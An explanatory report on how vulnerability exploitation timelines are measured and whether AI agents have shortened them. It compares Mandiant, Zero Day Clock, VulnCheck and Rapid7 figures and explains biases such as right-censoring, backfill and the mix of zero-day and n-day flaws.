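# Measuring how AI agents shorten the time between vulnerability disclosure and exploitation

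## The stages of a vulnerability's life and the dates that mark them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. When a vulnerability becomes public, users start installing the patch and attackers start writing an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Security researchers measure the "time to exploit" from the day the flaw or its patch became public to the first known attack, so the number is negative if the attack came first.

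Writing exploits used to depend on a small number of human experts. AI agents, which are language models that run programs, read the results and try again over many steps, can now do some of this work alone. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a model from their company, Anthropic, had turned recent security patches into working exploits without human help. It is harder to say how much this shortens the time between disclosure and exploitation, partly because a vulnerability passes through about ten events that can be dated, and published studies measure between different ones.

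### One flaw from discovery to the last patched machine

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in an open-source mail server on 2 March and reports it privately to the developers on 5 March. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, the researcher gives the developers a fixed period to release a fix before the details become public. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, gives 90 days as the common period. The developers finish writing the fix on 26 March. On 30 March they add it to the project's public code, where anyone can read it, but the version people run does not contain it yet. Disclosure comes on 20 April, when they publish an advisory and the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities. On 22 April, two days after disclosure, they release the patch in a form users can install.

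On 25 April somebody posts a proof of concept, which is code that crashes the server. It proves the flaw is real but gives an attacker no control. A working exploit exists on 30 April. On 6 May an intruder uses it to break into a company's server. This is the flaw's first exploitation in the wild, meaning an attack on a system whose owner did not agree to it. A small office installs the patch on 1 June, and the last vulnerable machine gets it on 30 September.

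Any two of these dates make an interval, and several of the intervals have names.

| Interval | Start | End | Length for the mail server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to fix | Report to the developers | Fix written | 21 days |
| Patch gap | Fix visible in public code | Patch release | 23 days |
| Disclosure to exploit | Disclosure | Working exploit | 10 days |
| Disclosure to attack | Disclosure | First exploitation in the wild | 16 days |
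| Exploit to installation | Working exploit | Patch installed (the office) | 32 days |
| Patch lag | Patch release | Patch installed (the office) | 40 days |

Time to exploit normally ends with an attack, though the name could suggest the publication of exploit code. For the mail server, it is 16 days from disclosure or 14 from the patch. An analyst who stops counting when exploit code is published will get a third number. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) separates the two events and never counts a proof of concept as exploitation.

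Real vulnerabilities seldom go through these stages in a fixed order. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, divides the defenders' work into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, but its sequence leaves out attackers. An earlier model, in *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), includes them. It runs from birth, discovery and disclosure through correction, publicity and "scripting" (when someone automates the attack) to death, when few vulnerable systems remain. Only the first three have to happen in that order, and the rest can follow disclosure in any order. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* (2020) found that the most common order of events fitted only 16% of 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019, and that more than half of the 473 already had exploit code by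 the time their CVE record appeared.

### What "the window" can mean

Warnings that "the window is closing" can refer to at least three rows of the table. Disclosure to exploit measures how quickly someone can build a working attack. Disclosure to attack also includes the time between having an exploit and using it. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. Exploit to installation is the period in which a particular machine is exposed, so unlike the other two, it is worse when it is longer.

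Suppose an AI agent had produced the mail-server exploit a week earlier, on 23 April, and the intruder had still needed until 6 May to find a victim. The time from disclosure to exploit would fall from 10 days to 3, a 70% cut. The time from disclosure to attack would stay at 16 days, and the time from exploit to installation would grow from 32 days to 39, a 22% increase. All three results would be accurate, so the agent's measured effect depends on which interval is used.

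*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a modelling paper, expresses the exposure of a machine as a formula:

Ω = max(0, T − δ/m)

T is the time the defender takes to fix the flaw, δ is the time attackers would need to develop a reliable exploit without AI, and m, which is at least 1, is the factor by which AI speeds them up. The paper counts δ from discovery, but for the small office it is simpler to count both T and δ from disclosure, which makes T 42 days and δ 10 days. The office is exposed for 32 days without AI, 37 days if AI doubles the attackers' speed, and 42 days if exploits appear instantly. Faster exploit writing can therefore add at most ten days to the office's exposure, while installing the patch a month sooner would shorten it by thirty days.

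Faster exploitation increases exposure proportionally more for users who patch quickly. If an exploit arrives on day 10, a user who installs the patch on day 12 is exposed for two days, and one who installs it on day 9 is not exposed at all. If the exploit arrives on day 0, they are exposed for twelve and nine days respectively.

"Patch gap" is also ambiguous. Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, a note to Chrome developers, uses it for the time between adding a fix to the public code and shipping it to users. Xiao and colleagues use it for the whole period in which some devices remain unpatched, and also for the shorter interval from fix to release, which had a median of 19 days for the Firefox patches they studied. Ressler's narrow sense is more useful because "patch lag" already covers the time from release to installation. It also separates the gap that developers can close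 by releasing sooner from patch lag, which depends mostly on the people who run the machines.

### Zero-days, n-days and what a patch gives away

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, uses this definition and counts 90 zero-days for 2025. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) instead defines a zero-day as a vulnerability exploited before it is disclosed. The two definitions often agree because disclosure and the patch often come on the same day. For the mail server, an attack on 21 April, after the advisory but before the patch, would make the flaw a zero-day under Google's definition but not under Bilge and Dumitras's.

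An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and patched but remains on machines that lack the patch. A flaw can start as a zero-day and become an n-day, as Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, documented for CVE-2018-4878 in Adobe's Flash Player. A North Korean group was exploiting the flaw by 3 September 2017, before its disclosure. A Russian group was using it within eight days of disclosure, and financially motivated criminals and another North Korean group were using it within about a month.

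That history shows a weakness in any measure that stops at the first attack. The Flash flaw's time to exploit is negative because of the September 2017 attack, and no later attack can change it. If AI had let the Russian group start after one day instead of eight, the figure would be the same, even though many more people would have been at risk sooner. Charrier and colleagues instead look at the time from disclosure to widespread exploitation by several groups, and report that it is shrinking for n-days. They relate the trend to espionage groups linked to China, which may be developing exploits faster and sharing them with each other more readily.

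Patches help attackers because a security fix has to change the faulty part of the program. Comparing the old version with the new one narrows the search from the whole program to the few places that differ, and the change often shows what was wrong, such as a missing check on the size of an input. Xiao and colleagues call the patch a "roadmap to the bug". Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patch to compare. Results on how much AI helps with n-days therefore do not carry over to finding new zero-days, or vice versa.

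In open-source projects, the code that fixes a vulnerability can be public before any user has the patch. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, divided the life of a Firefox vulnerability into six dated steps: filing the bug, adding the fix to the main public code, adding it to the release versions, releasing the update, announcing the vulnerability and applying the update. Anyone could read the fix from the second step on. The main repository received an average of 38.6 changes a day, of which 0.34 fixed vulnerabilities. Barth and colleagues found that the other changes did little to hide these fixes from attackers, contrary to the conventional wisdom, and argued that projects should keep security fixes private until release. Ressler likewise tells Chrome's developers to ship fixes quickly rather than disguise them, because attackers will work around the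 disguise.

### What earlier studies measured

Arbaugh and colleagues tested their model on intrusion reports that CERT/CC had received between 1996 and 1999, choosing the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents. In each case a patch existed at least a month before sites reported intrusions. One of the three was in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers. The discoverer published the details in February 1996, and instructions for fixing the flaw followed within weeks. A script that automated the attack appeared in June, intrusions rose sharply in August, and they continued until November 1998. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating an attack, not disclosure alone, sets off widespread intrusions. Three cases of self-reported data cannot establish a general rule, but the finding is relevant to AI agents. A script let people with little skill carry out attacks,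 and an agent that writes exploits on request could do the same without anyone publishing a script first.

Bilge and Dumitras studied attacks that began before disclosure. They had records of the program files that 11 million computers with Symantec's security software had downloaded, and they searched these for files that Symantec later linked to known vulnerabilities. They counted a file that appeared before the disclosure date as a sign of a zero-day attack. They found 18 vulnerabilities that had been attacked before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of 8 months. Bilge and Dumitras advise reading these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records did. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

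For four of the 18, public databases also listed a release date for exploit code. All four dates fell within a day of disclosure, although attackers had already been using exploits for at least eight months. Someone using only these databases would have estimated the time to exploit at about zero.

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied the publication of exploit code across 75,807 vulnerabilities. Only 3,164 of them had a public exploit in the six years covered. For those, the median time to exploit publication was 2 days and the mean was 91 days.

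The median of two days and the mean of 91 days are both correct. Half of the exploits appeared within two days, but a few very long waits can dominate the mean. For example, five flaws with delays of 0, 1, 2, 10 and 442 days have this median and mean. If AI agents cut the longest delay from 442 days to 42, a report of the mean alone would show a drop from 91 days to 11, while a report of the median alone would show no change. Both numbers also leave out the roughly 96% of vulnerabilities that had no public exploit.

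Averages are less useful when some values are negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and a second flaw 100 days after its patch, the mean is zero, which describes neither. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report negative and positive intervals separately, arguing that a mean over zero-days and n-days mixes two populations.

### What a measurement of AI uplift needs

AI uplift is the difference AI makes to the speed, cost or success of a task, compared with doing the task without that AI. To be measurable, a claim that AI speeds up exploitation must name a stage, such as getting from a released patch to a working exploit, with one event that starts the clock and one that stops it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy insist on exactly one start and one end for each metric, because values stop being comparable when the start changes without being reported.

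*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures whether the first evidence of exploitation came within 60 days of a CVE's publication, and separately whether it came within 90 days. It applies each measure only to vulnerabilities that had been public for the full period. This guards against right-censoring, which is the loss of late events because observation ended before they happened. Even when the events are well chosen, their recorded dates may be inaccurate, since a catalogue usually lists an exploited flaw some time after the attacks began.

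The hardest part of measuring AI's effect is finding out how long exploitation would have taken without it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduces a public data series in which the time to exploit falls steeply. It concludes that the data do not prove AI caused the fall, which began before AI agents existed. Wider sharing of exploits among attackers would also shorten the time to exploit.

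Human baselines from before AI can mislead when used as a substitute. The RAND Corporation's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) gave a median of 22 days for developing a working exploit, but for zero-days, which had no patch to consult. Comparing that figure with the time taken by an AI agent that starts from a patch would attribute to the agent any time saved by having the patch. A fair test gives people of similar skill the same flaws and starting information, gives only some of them the model, and times both groups to the same event. A laboratory can run this test for a working exploit but not for the first attack. Evidence of the first attack is usually a date in a public record, and the date alone doesn't show whether the attacker used AI.

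## Google's yearly average and the Zero Day Clock

Two published series show the time to exploit falling to zero or below. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, produces one from the attacks it tracks, with figures going back to 2018. The other is the Zero Day Clock, a public website that combines several lists of exploited flaws. Neither series records whether attackers used AI, so readers can only infer AI's role from when the fall happened and which flaws it affected.

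### Google's average from 2018 to 2025

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The averages up to early 2021 appear in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a digest of Mandiant's research. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives those for 2021 to 2023, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two. The series is yearly only from 2023. Each earlier average covers more than a year, and the periods covered by the 44-day and 32-day averages overlap.

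Mandiant analysed 138 vulnerabilities that became public in 2023 and that attackers exploited in the wild. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security community site, reports that attackers first exploited 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The average of five days covers both groups. Because 70% of the flaws had negative times to exploit, the median was below zero even though the mean was above it. The same was true of 2021–22, when zero-days made up 62% of the sample and the mean was 32 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

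The averages for 2024 and 2025 must include zero-days, because those averages are negative and only zero-days have negative times. The averages for 2021–22 and 2023 also include them, since they cover attacks both before and after the patch or disclosure. SoS-VO gives the 63-day and 44-day averages without a breakdown, so those two could have left zero-days out. If they did, some of the drop from 44 days to 32 came from a change in what Mandiant counted. The definition of a zero-day has been stable since then, as Mandiant used the same one in its review of 2022 as Google's threat intelligence group did for 2025.

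### How the share of zero-days moves the average

Even with fixed definitions, the average depends on how many of the flaws are zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit n-days an average of 60 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it. The mean is then about 10 days in a sample with 62% zero-days, 4 days with 70%, and −4 days with 80%, even though nobody is writing exploits any faster.

The real share did rise in 2023. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a similar finding from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022.

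The zero-day share rose by eight percentage points, which is probably too little to explain the whole drop in the mean from 32 days to 5. For the share alone to explain it, attackers would have to exploit the average n-day about 340 days later than the average zero-day, or roughly 240 days after its patch. But CPO Magazine reports that attackers took more than six months to exploit only two of the n-days in the 2023 sample. That count may be too low, since Mandiant published in October 2024, when the last of the 2023 flaws had been public for less than ten months. Still, it supports Mandiant's explanation that zero-days had become more common and that attackers were also exploiting n-days sooner.

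The share of zero-days among exploited vulnerabilities seems to have stayed about the same after 2023. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and, in a later study, 127 exploited vulnerabilities for the same year. If the two counts cover the same flaws, zero-days made up 71%. The number of zero-days hasn't grown steadily either. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives 106 for 2021 and 97 for 2023, with a lower count in between. The fall from 5 days to −7 therefore needs another explanation, and faster n-day exploitation is only one possibility.

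Another possible explanation for the change since 2023 is that investigators traced some zero-day attacks further back. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the summary of Mandiant's annual report, describes intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. If investigators learned that attackers first used one zero-day 400 days before its patch, rather than on the day of the patch, the mean for a sample of 127 flaws would fall by about three days. Four such corrections would account for the whole change. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they often have no record of when a long intrusion began. The mean therefore depends on how many of these start dates investigators can recover.

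### Google's 2026 study of disclosure and exploitation

According to Kutscher's summary, attackers were using AI to speed up parts of their work, but Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". In Mandiant's view, most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

By September 2026 Google's researchers had gone further, concluding in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reports the main figures in *Google*, a news story for The Record. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Woollacott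 (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports growth of almost 100%, which must be based on a different comparison.

Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers who quickly built exploits for high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest, more cautiously, that attackers may find it easier to attack n-days by having language models compare patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code than to discover zero-days. This is plausible, because a patch shows where the flaw is. But a count of exploited flaws cannot show how attackers wrote the exploits, and with twice as many flaws to choose from, attackers might have exploited more of them even without language models.

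The study's main example has the same limitation. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and six groups were within seven. Greig's account does not establish that any of them used AI to exploit the flaw. Attackers could already move this fast in 2018, when a Russian group took no more than eight days to start using the Flash Player flaw described earlier.

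AI could also shorten the average by changing which flaws become public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws found with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a machine over a network. Attackers value these flaws, so they may exploit them sooner than others. The average would then fall even if attackers could write a given exploit no faster than before.

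If Google's researchers are right about n-days, the yearly mean is a poor way to detect the change. The invented sample had 70% zero-days and a mean of 4 days. Suppose AI halves the time needed to exploit an n-day from 60 days to 30, and attackers respond by exploiting many more of them, until n-days make up 60% of the sample. The mean rises to 10 days, even though attackers now exploit n-days twice as fast.

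### VulnCheck's and Rapid7's figures

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) that is larger than the one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 28.93% of the catalog's flaws for 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record appeared. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23.43%, or 116 of 495 flaws. Over the same period the median time from CVE publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

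So attackers exploited a smaller share of flaws at publication, but exploited the typical flaw sooner. Faster n-day exploitation would produce this pattern, but so could a growing supply of new flaws. VulnCheck groups flaws by when they entered its catalog, whatever their age. When many new CVEs appear at once, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, so the ones they exploit tend to be newer. CVE publications grew by 45% over the previous six months, while additions to the catalog grew by 10%.

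VulnCheck also counted the flaws that entered the catalog within 31 days of publication and found no acceleration. It counted roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If AI agents were turning new disclosures into attacks within days on a large scale, this number should have grown. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often arrives late and that its most recent groups are incomplete.

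The security firm Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) uses a narrower measure, the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalog. It covers flaws with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 that were later listed, grouped by the year they became public. The median time fell from 8.5 days for 2024 flaws to 5.0 for 2025 flaws, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. Faster work at CISA would shorten these times even if attackers kept the same pace. The 2024 flaws also had a year longer to be listed, which could account for part of the fall in the mean.

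Rapid7 names AI as one cause of faster exploitation, along with criminals who sell access to networks they have broken into and groups that pool their expertise. Its figures do not separate the effects of these causes.

### How the Zero Day Clock works

Sergej Epp, chief information security officer of the security company Sysdig, created the Clock, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists supporters from across the industry, including Heather Adkins of Google.

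According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the site includes only vulnerabilities whose exploitation CISA or VulnCheck has confirmed, about 1.5% of all CVEs. It measures the time to exploit from the date the CVE record appears in the US National Vulnerability Database, normally to the date given in a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA opened its catalog in November 2021, so for CVEs published before 2022 the site can instead use a date from VulnCheck's database of exploit code. It groups the flaws by the year in their CVE number. The site leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values when it calculates the mean, and it counts any flaw with a time to exploit of zero or less as a "zero-day".

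| CVE year | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Zero or less | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 (part) | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

Zero Day Clock has not defined a first exploit consistently. On its "About" page, the site counts the earliest date from any of its sources, including the day someone created a proof-of-concept repository on GitHub, and sets negative times to zero for the median. The methodology page requires confirmed exploitation and keeps negative times down to −180 days. In a critical blog post, *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) found a similar conflict elsewhere on the site, where one page ended the interval at confirmed exploitation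 and another at the availability of an exploit. As the mail-server example showed, those events can be days apart.

Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, so has an interest in the comparison. But the objection about dates is easy to check. A CVE record often appears after the flaw is public. For example, a vendor might publish an advisory and a patch on 1 March, attackers might exploit the flaw on 5 March, and the CVE record might appear on 10 March. The flaw is an n-day exploited after four days if counted from the advisory, but the Clock counts from the CVE record and lists it as a zero-day with a time of −5 days. Errors like this may help explain why Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the Clock and only 89 in VulnDB.

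The early years have the opposite problem, because measured times can be too long. CISA's catalog opened in November 2021, so flaws backfilled from earlier years can't have a listing date before then. If attackers exploited a flaw within a week of its disclosure in June 2018, but the only record is a CISA listing, the measured time is more than 1,200 days. Dates from the exploit database correct some of these cases, but they record when code became available rather than when an attack took place. The 2018 median of 771 days therefore reflects both how long attackers took and how late exploitation was recorded.

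The Clock also excludes cases where exploitation began more than 180 days before disclosure. According to the site's methodology, real zero-day campaigns typically start 30 to 90 days before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras's Symantec study, described earlier, found a median of 8 months, so the rule would have dropped at least half of their cases. Dropping very negative values raises the median, so this rule works against the Clock's downward trend.

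*Certifying Ghosts* repeated the analysis with the European Union's vulnerability database, counting from CVE publication to catalog listing. The median was 202 days for 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. This checks the dating rule but isn't independent evidence, because 1,628 of the 1,632 flaws are also in CISA's catalog. *Certifying Ghosts* treats the whole fall from about 200 days as free of backfill, but most of the 2021 flaws became public before CISA's catalog opened in November 2021. The fall from 24 days in 2022 to 5 in 2023 is more reliable.

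### Attacks that have not happened yet

Four measures of exploitation for 2025 give very different results.

| Series | Start | End | Flaws included | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security on Google's average | Patch release | First known attack | Those Google tracks | Mean −7 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Entered the catalog in 2025 | Median 120 days |
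| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Severe flaws published in 2025 | Median 5 days |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Date in a KEV catalog | CVE number from 2025 | Median 0 days |

VulnCheck's median time to exploitation is 120 days and the Clock's is zero, although the Clock takes much of its data from VulnCheck's catalog. An open database of dated evidence, which the next section covers, gives 298 days. Much of the difference comes from how the analysts group the flaws. VulnCheck's figure for 2025 includes old flaws that attackers first exploited that year. The Clock's includes only flaws numbered in 2025, so it cannot yet include a five-year delay.

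This is the right-censoring described earlier. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities are disclosed on the same day, and attackers exploit 40 of them that day, 20 on day 30 and 40 on day 500. The median time to exploitation is 30 days. But an analyst who looks after six months sees only the first 60 exploited vulnerabilities, 40 of them with a time of zero, and finds a median of 0 days.

| | After 500 days | After six months |
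|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in the data | 100 | 60 |
| Median | 30 days | 0 days |
| Mean | 206 days | 10 days |
| Exploited on day 0 | 40% | 67% |
| Still unexploited after six weeks | 40% | 0% |

The attackers behaved identically in both columns. If the analyst compared this group with an older one that had complete data, exploitation would appear to have sped up enormously.

The bottom row of the table matters for the Clock's survival curves. Each curve follows the exploited flaws disclosed in one year and shows what share of them attackers had not yet exploited a given number of days after disclosure. A flaw enters the curve only once somebody has recorded its exploitation. A vulnerability disclosed in January 2026 that attackers first use in 2027 is therefore missing from the 2026 curve for now, and will raise the curve when it is added. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes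 and quantifies the effects of AI* does not account for this when it reports that no flaw from 2026 remains unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from 2025.

The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence. They covered 44 flaws in the methodology's table and about 73 when *Certifying Ghosts* copied the data on 1 July. The 2025 median is more stable, but it could still change. About 261 of the 483 flaws had a time of zero or less. If attackers later exploit about 40 more flaws from that year, those 261 will no longer be a majority and the median will rise above zero, though perhaps not by much. That many late cases would not be unusual, since in the first half of 2026 alone VulnCheck recorded 56 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came between one and two years after publication.

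Censoring explains little of the Clock's fall up to 2022, because even the flaws from that year had been public for more than three years by the spring of 2026. Backfill raises the values for those older groups while censoring lowers the recent ones, so together they make the decline look steeper than it was. Counting only attacks within the same fixed number of days for every group, as some studies do, would remove the effect of censoring but not of backfill.

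### Whether AI caused the fall

Most of the fall in both measures came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The Clock's median dropped by 766 days between 2018 and 2023 and by about 5 days afterwards. Google's mean dropped by 58 days up to 2023 and by 12 days from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Certifying Ghosts* cites one of the first demonstrations that an agent could exploit real disclosed flaws, which dates from April 2024. That agent used GPT-4 and exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them.

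Other data from before 2023 also show quick exploitation. According to TechTarget, the median time from disclosure to exploitation for the vulnerabilities in Rapid7's *2022 Vulnerability Intelligence Report* was one day, and attackers exploited 56% within a week. Rapid7 chose notable threats, so these vulnerabilities were not typical, but they show that people could exploit attractive targets within days without an AI agent.

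Even when compared as ratios, the declines in the Clock's median don't show an acceleration when agents arrived. Ratios are the fairer comparison because a median of 5.3 days cannot fall by hundreds of days. From 2022 to 2023, before agents could do this work, the median fell nearly thirteenfold, from 68 days to 5.3. From 2023 to 2024 it fell roughly elevenfold, to 0.5 days. *Certifying Ghosts* also cautions against relying on values below one day, since many of the underlying records give only a date.

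The Clock's fitted curve does not settle the question either. The site fits an exponential decay to the yearly medians, and the curve accounts for 98% of their variation (R² = 0.98). Nearly all of that variation comes from the early years, when the medians were several hundred days, so a change of a few days after 2023 would hardly affect the fit, whatever caused it. The curve also fits poorly in the years when AI could have mattered. It does not reach a median of one day until 2028, although the measured median was already below one day in 2024.

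The timing rules out AI agents as the main cause of the fall up to 2023. They may have contributed since, and the best evidence that they have comes from 2026. Google's researchers found more exploited flaws without a flood of zero-days, and VulnCheck found a shorter median and a smaller share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication. Faster n-day exploitation would produce both changes, and Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic have shown that a model can turn a patch into a working exploit without human help. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Mandiant's judgement that AI was not the direct cause of breaches applied to 2025, so it doesn't contradict these later findings.

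VulnCheck nevertheless describes the impact of AI-assisted discovery and frontier models so far as "real but modest". Its flat count of flaws exploited within 31 days is the strongest evidence against a large effect by mid-2026. Google's higher count does not refute this evidence, because the two companies track different flaws. VulnCheck's catalog gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, a third of them in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. Google counted 141 flaws in eight months. Exploitation could have sped up for the flaws Google follows without speeding up across VulnCheck's broader list.

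The surge in disclosures makes the 2026 figures harder to interpret, because more new flaws would raise the number of exploited n-days even if attackers worked no faster. Faster exploit writing would also shorten the time from patch to attack for flaws of the same kind and severity, but none of these series reports that interval separately.

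## What an open database of dated evidence can and cannot show

To measure how quickly attackers exploit a vulnerability after its patch, an analyst needs to know when the patch became available and when the attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, searched public records for both dates. In November 2026 they reported that only 590 of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities had both, and that most of the exploitation dates were the dates of catalog entries, not of the first attacks. These records can't yet show whether AI has made attackers faster, but the study shows which of them would have to improve.

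### How the evidence model works

The dates come from Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source database that CIRCL leads and co-funds with the European Union (Dulaunoy and Bonhomme, *Beyond CVEs*, 2025). On 3 November 2026, the copy they studied held 418,263 CVE records, machine-readable advisories from 53 providers, 6,470 entries from KEV catalogs, and tens of thousands of "sightings". A sighting is one observer's report of an event, such as an attack or the publication of a proof of concept.

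For each vulnerability, a program looks for the dates of seven events: discovery, report to the vendor, the vendor's acknowledgement, disclosure, publication of a proof of concept, exploitation and patch. With one narrow exception, it accepts a date only from a field with a defined meaning, such as "fix available", and ignores free text. The record must also be explicitly about that vulnerability, because databases often link flaws that are only related.

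Even a record about the right flaw can give the wrong date. One advisory from 2024 was later updated to include a vulnerability from 2026. Counting from the advisory's original date gave 744 days from disclosure to patch instead of 21. To avoid this error, the exception for free text lets the program look for wording such as "Added CVE-…" and use the date of that revision.

When several records date the same event, the program uses the earliest date. An accurate report cannot predate the attack it describes, so the earliest report is the closest to the attack.

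Many records give a day but no time, and some fill in midnight as the time. In both cases, the program assumes the event could have happened at any time that day. If a flaw's patch and first attack are both dated 5 May, the patch could have come up to a day before or after the attack, so the program reports the order as unknown instead of recording an interval of zero. Of the 590 flaws with dates for both the patch and the first attack, 439 have at least one date without a time. If AI shortened the time between patch and attack from twelve hours to one, most of these records could not show the change.

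The program also keeps the source, field and original value for every date, so anyone who doubts an interval can look up the two records used to calculate it.

### Which events have dates

| Event | Vulnerabilities with a date | Share of 3,758 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3,756 | 99.9% |
| Disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Public proof of concept | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
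| Report to the vendor | 0 | 0% |
| Vendor's acknowledgement | 0 | 0% |

The table covers every vulnerability with evidence of exploitation in the database, so the first row is high by design. The other rows show what publishers choose to release. The data contains no dates for when vulnerabilities were reported to vendors, so nobody can use it to measure how long vendors take to fix exploited flaws, or whether AI is helping them do it faster.

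A vulnerability with no patch date in the database may still have a patch. Of the 3,168 such vulnerabilities, 821 have a link that somebody labelled as a patch, but CVE records have no field for the date of the release that contains the patch. In one case that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe, the link led to a code change that no release yet included, so users could not install it. In another, the database listed a flaw as unpatched although the fixed version had come out 20 days before disclosure.

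Of the 590 patch dates, 323 come from Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, and 209 come from Microsoft. Red Hat's patch dates record when it released a fix in its own package of a program, which can be months after the original developers released theirs. Red Hat also supplied all but one of the discovery dates, which record when it learned of a flaw. More than half of the discovery dates are later than the public disclosure.

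### Listing dates as upper bounds

Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 are the day a KEV catalog listed the vulnerability. A catalog can list a vulnerability only after somebody has seen an attack, so an accurate listing date is the latest day exploitation could have begun. Readers cannot tell from that date how much earlier the attacks started.

The measured time from disclosure to exploitation can vary widely depending on which source dates the exploitation. Zyxel published its advisory for CVE-2020-29583, a flaw in its firewalls, on 23 December 2020, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2020-29583 Zyxel USG Hard-Coded Admin Creds*. SecurityWeek reported that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scans and attacks, saw the first exploitation attempts on 3 January 2021. CISA listed the flaw in its KEV catalog when the catalog opened on 3 November 2021. For this flaw, the time is 11 days by GreyNoise's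 observation and 315 days by CISA's listing.

The Zyxel record published by GCVE, an initiative for publishing vulnerability data without a single central authority, gives 3 November 2021 as the date exploitation was "first seen". CISA publishes only the date it added a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the conversion to GCVE's format copies that date into the "first seen" field. A date in that field is therefore not necessarily when anyone first observed exploitation.

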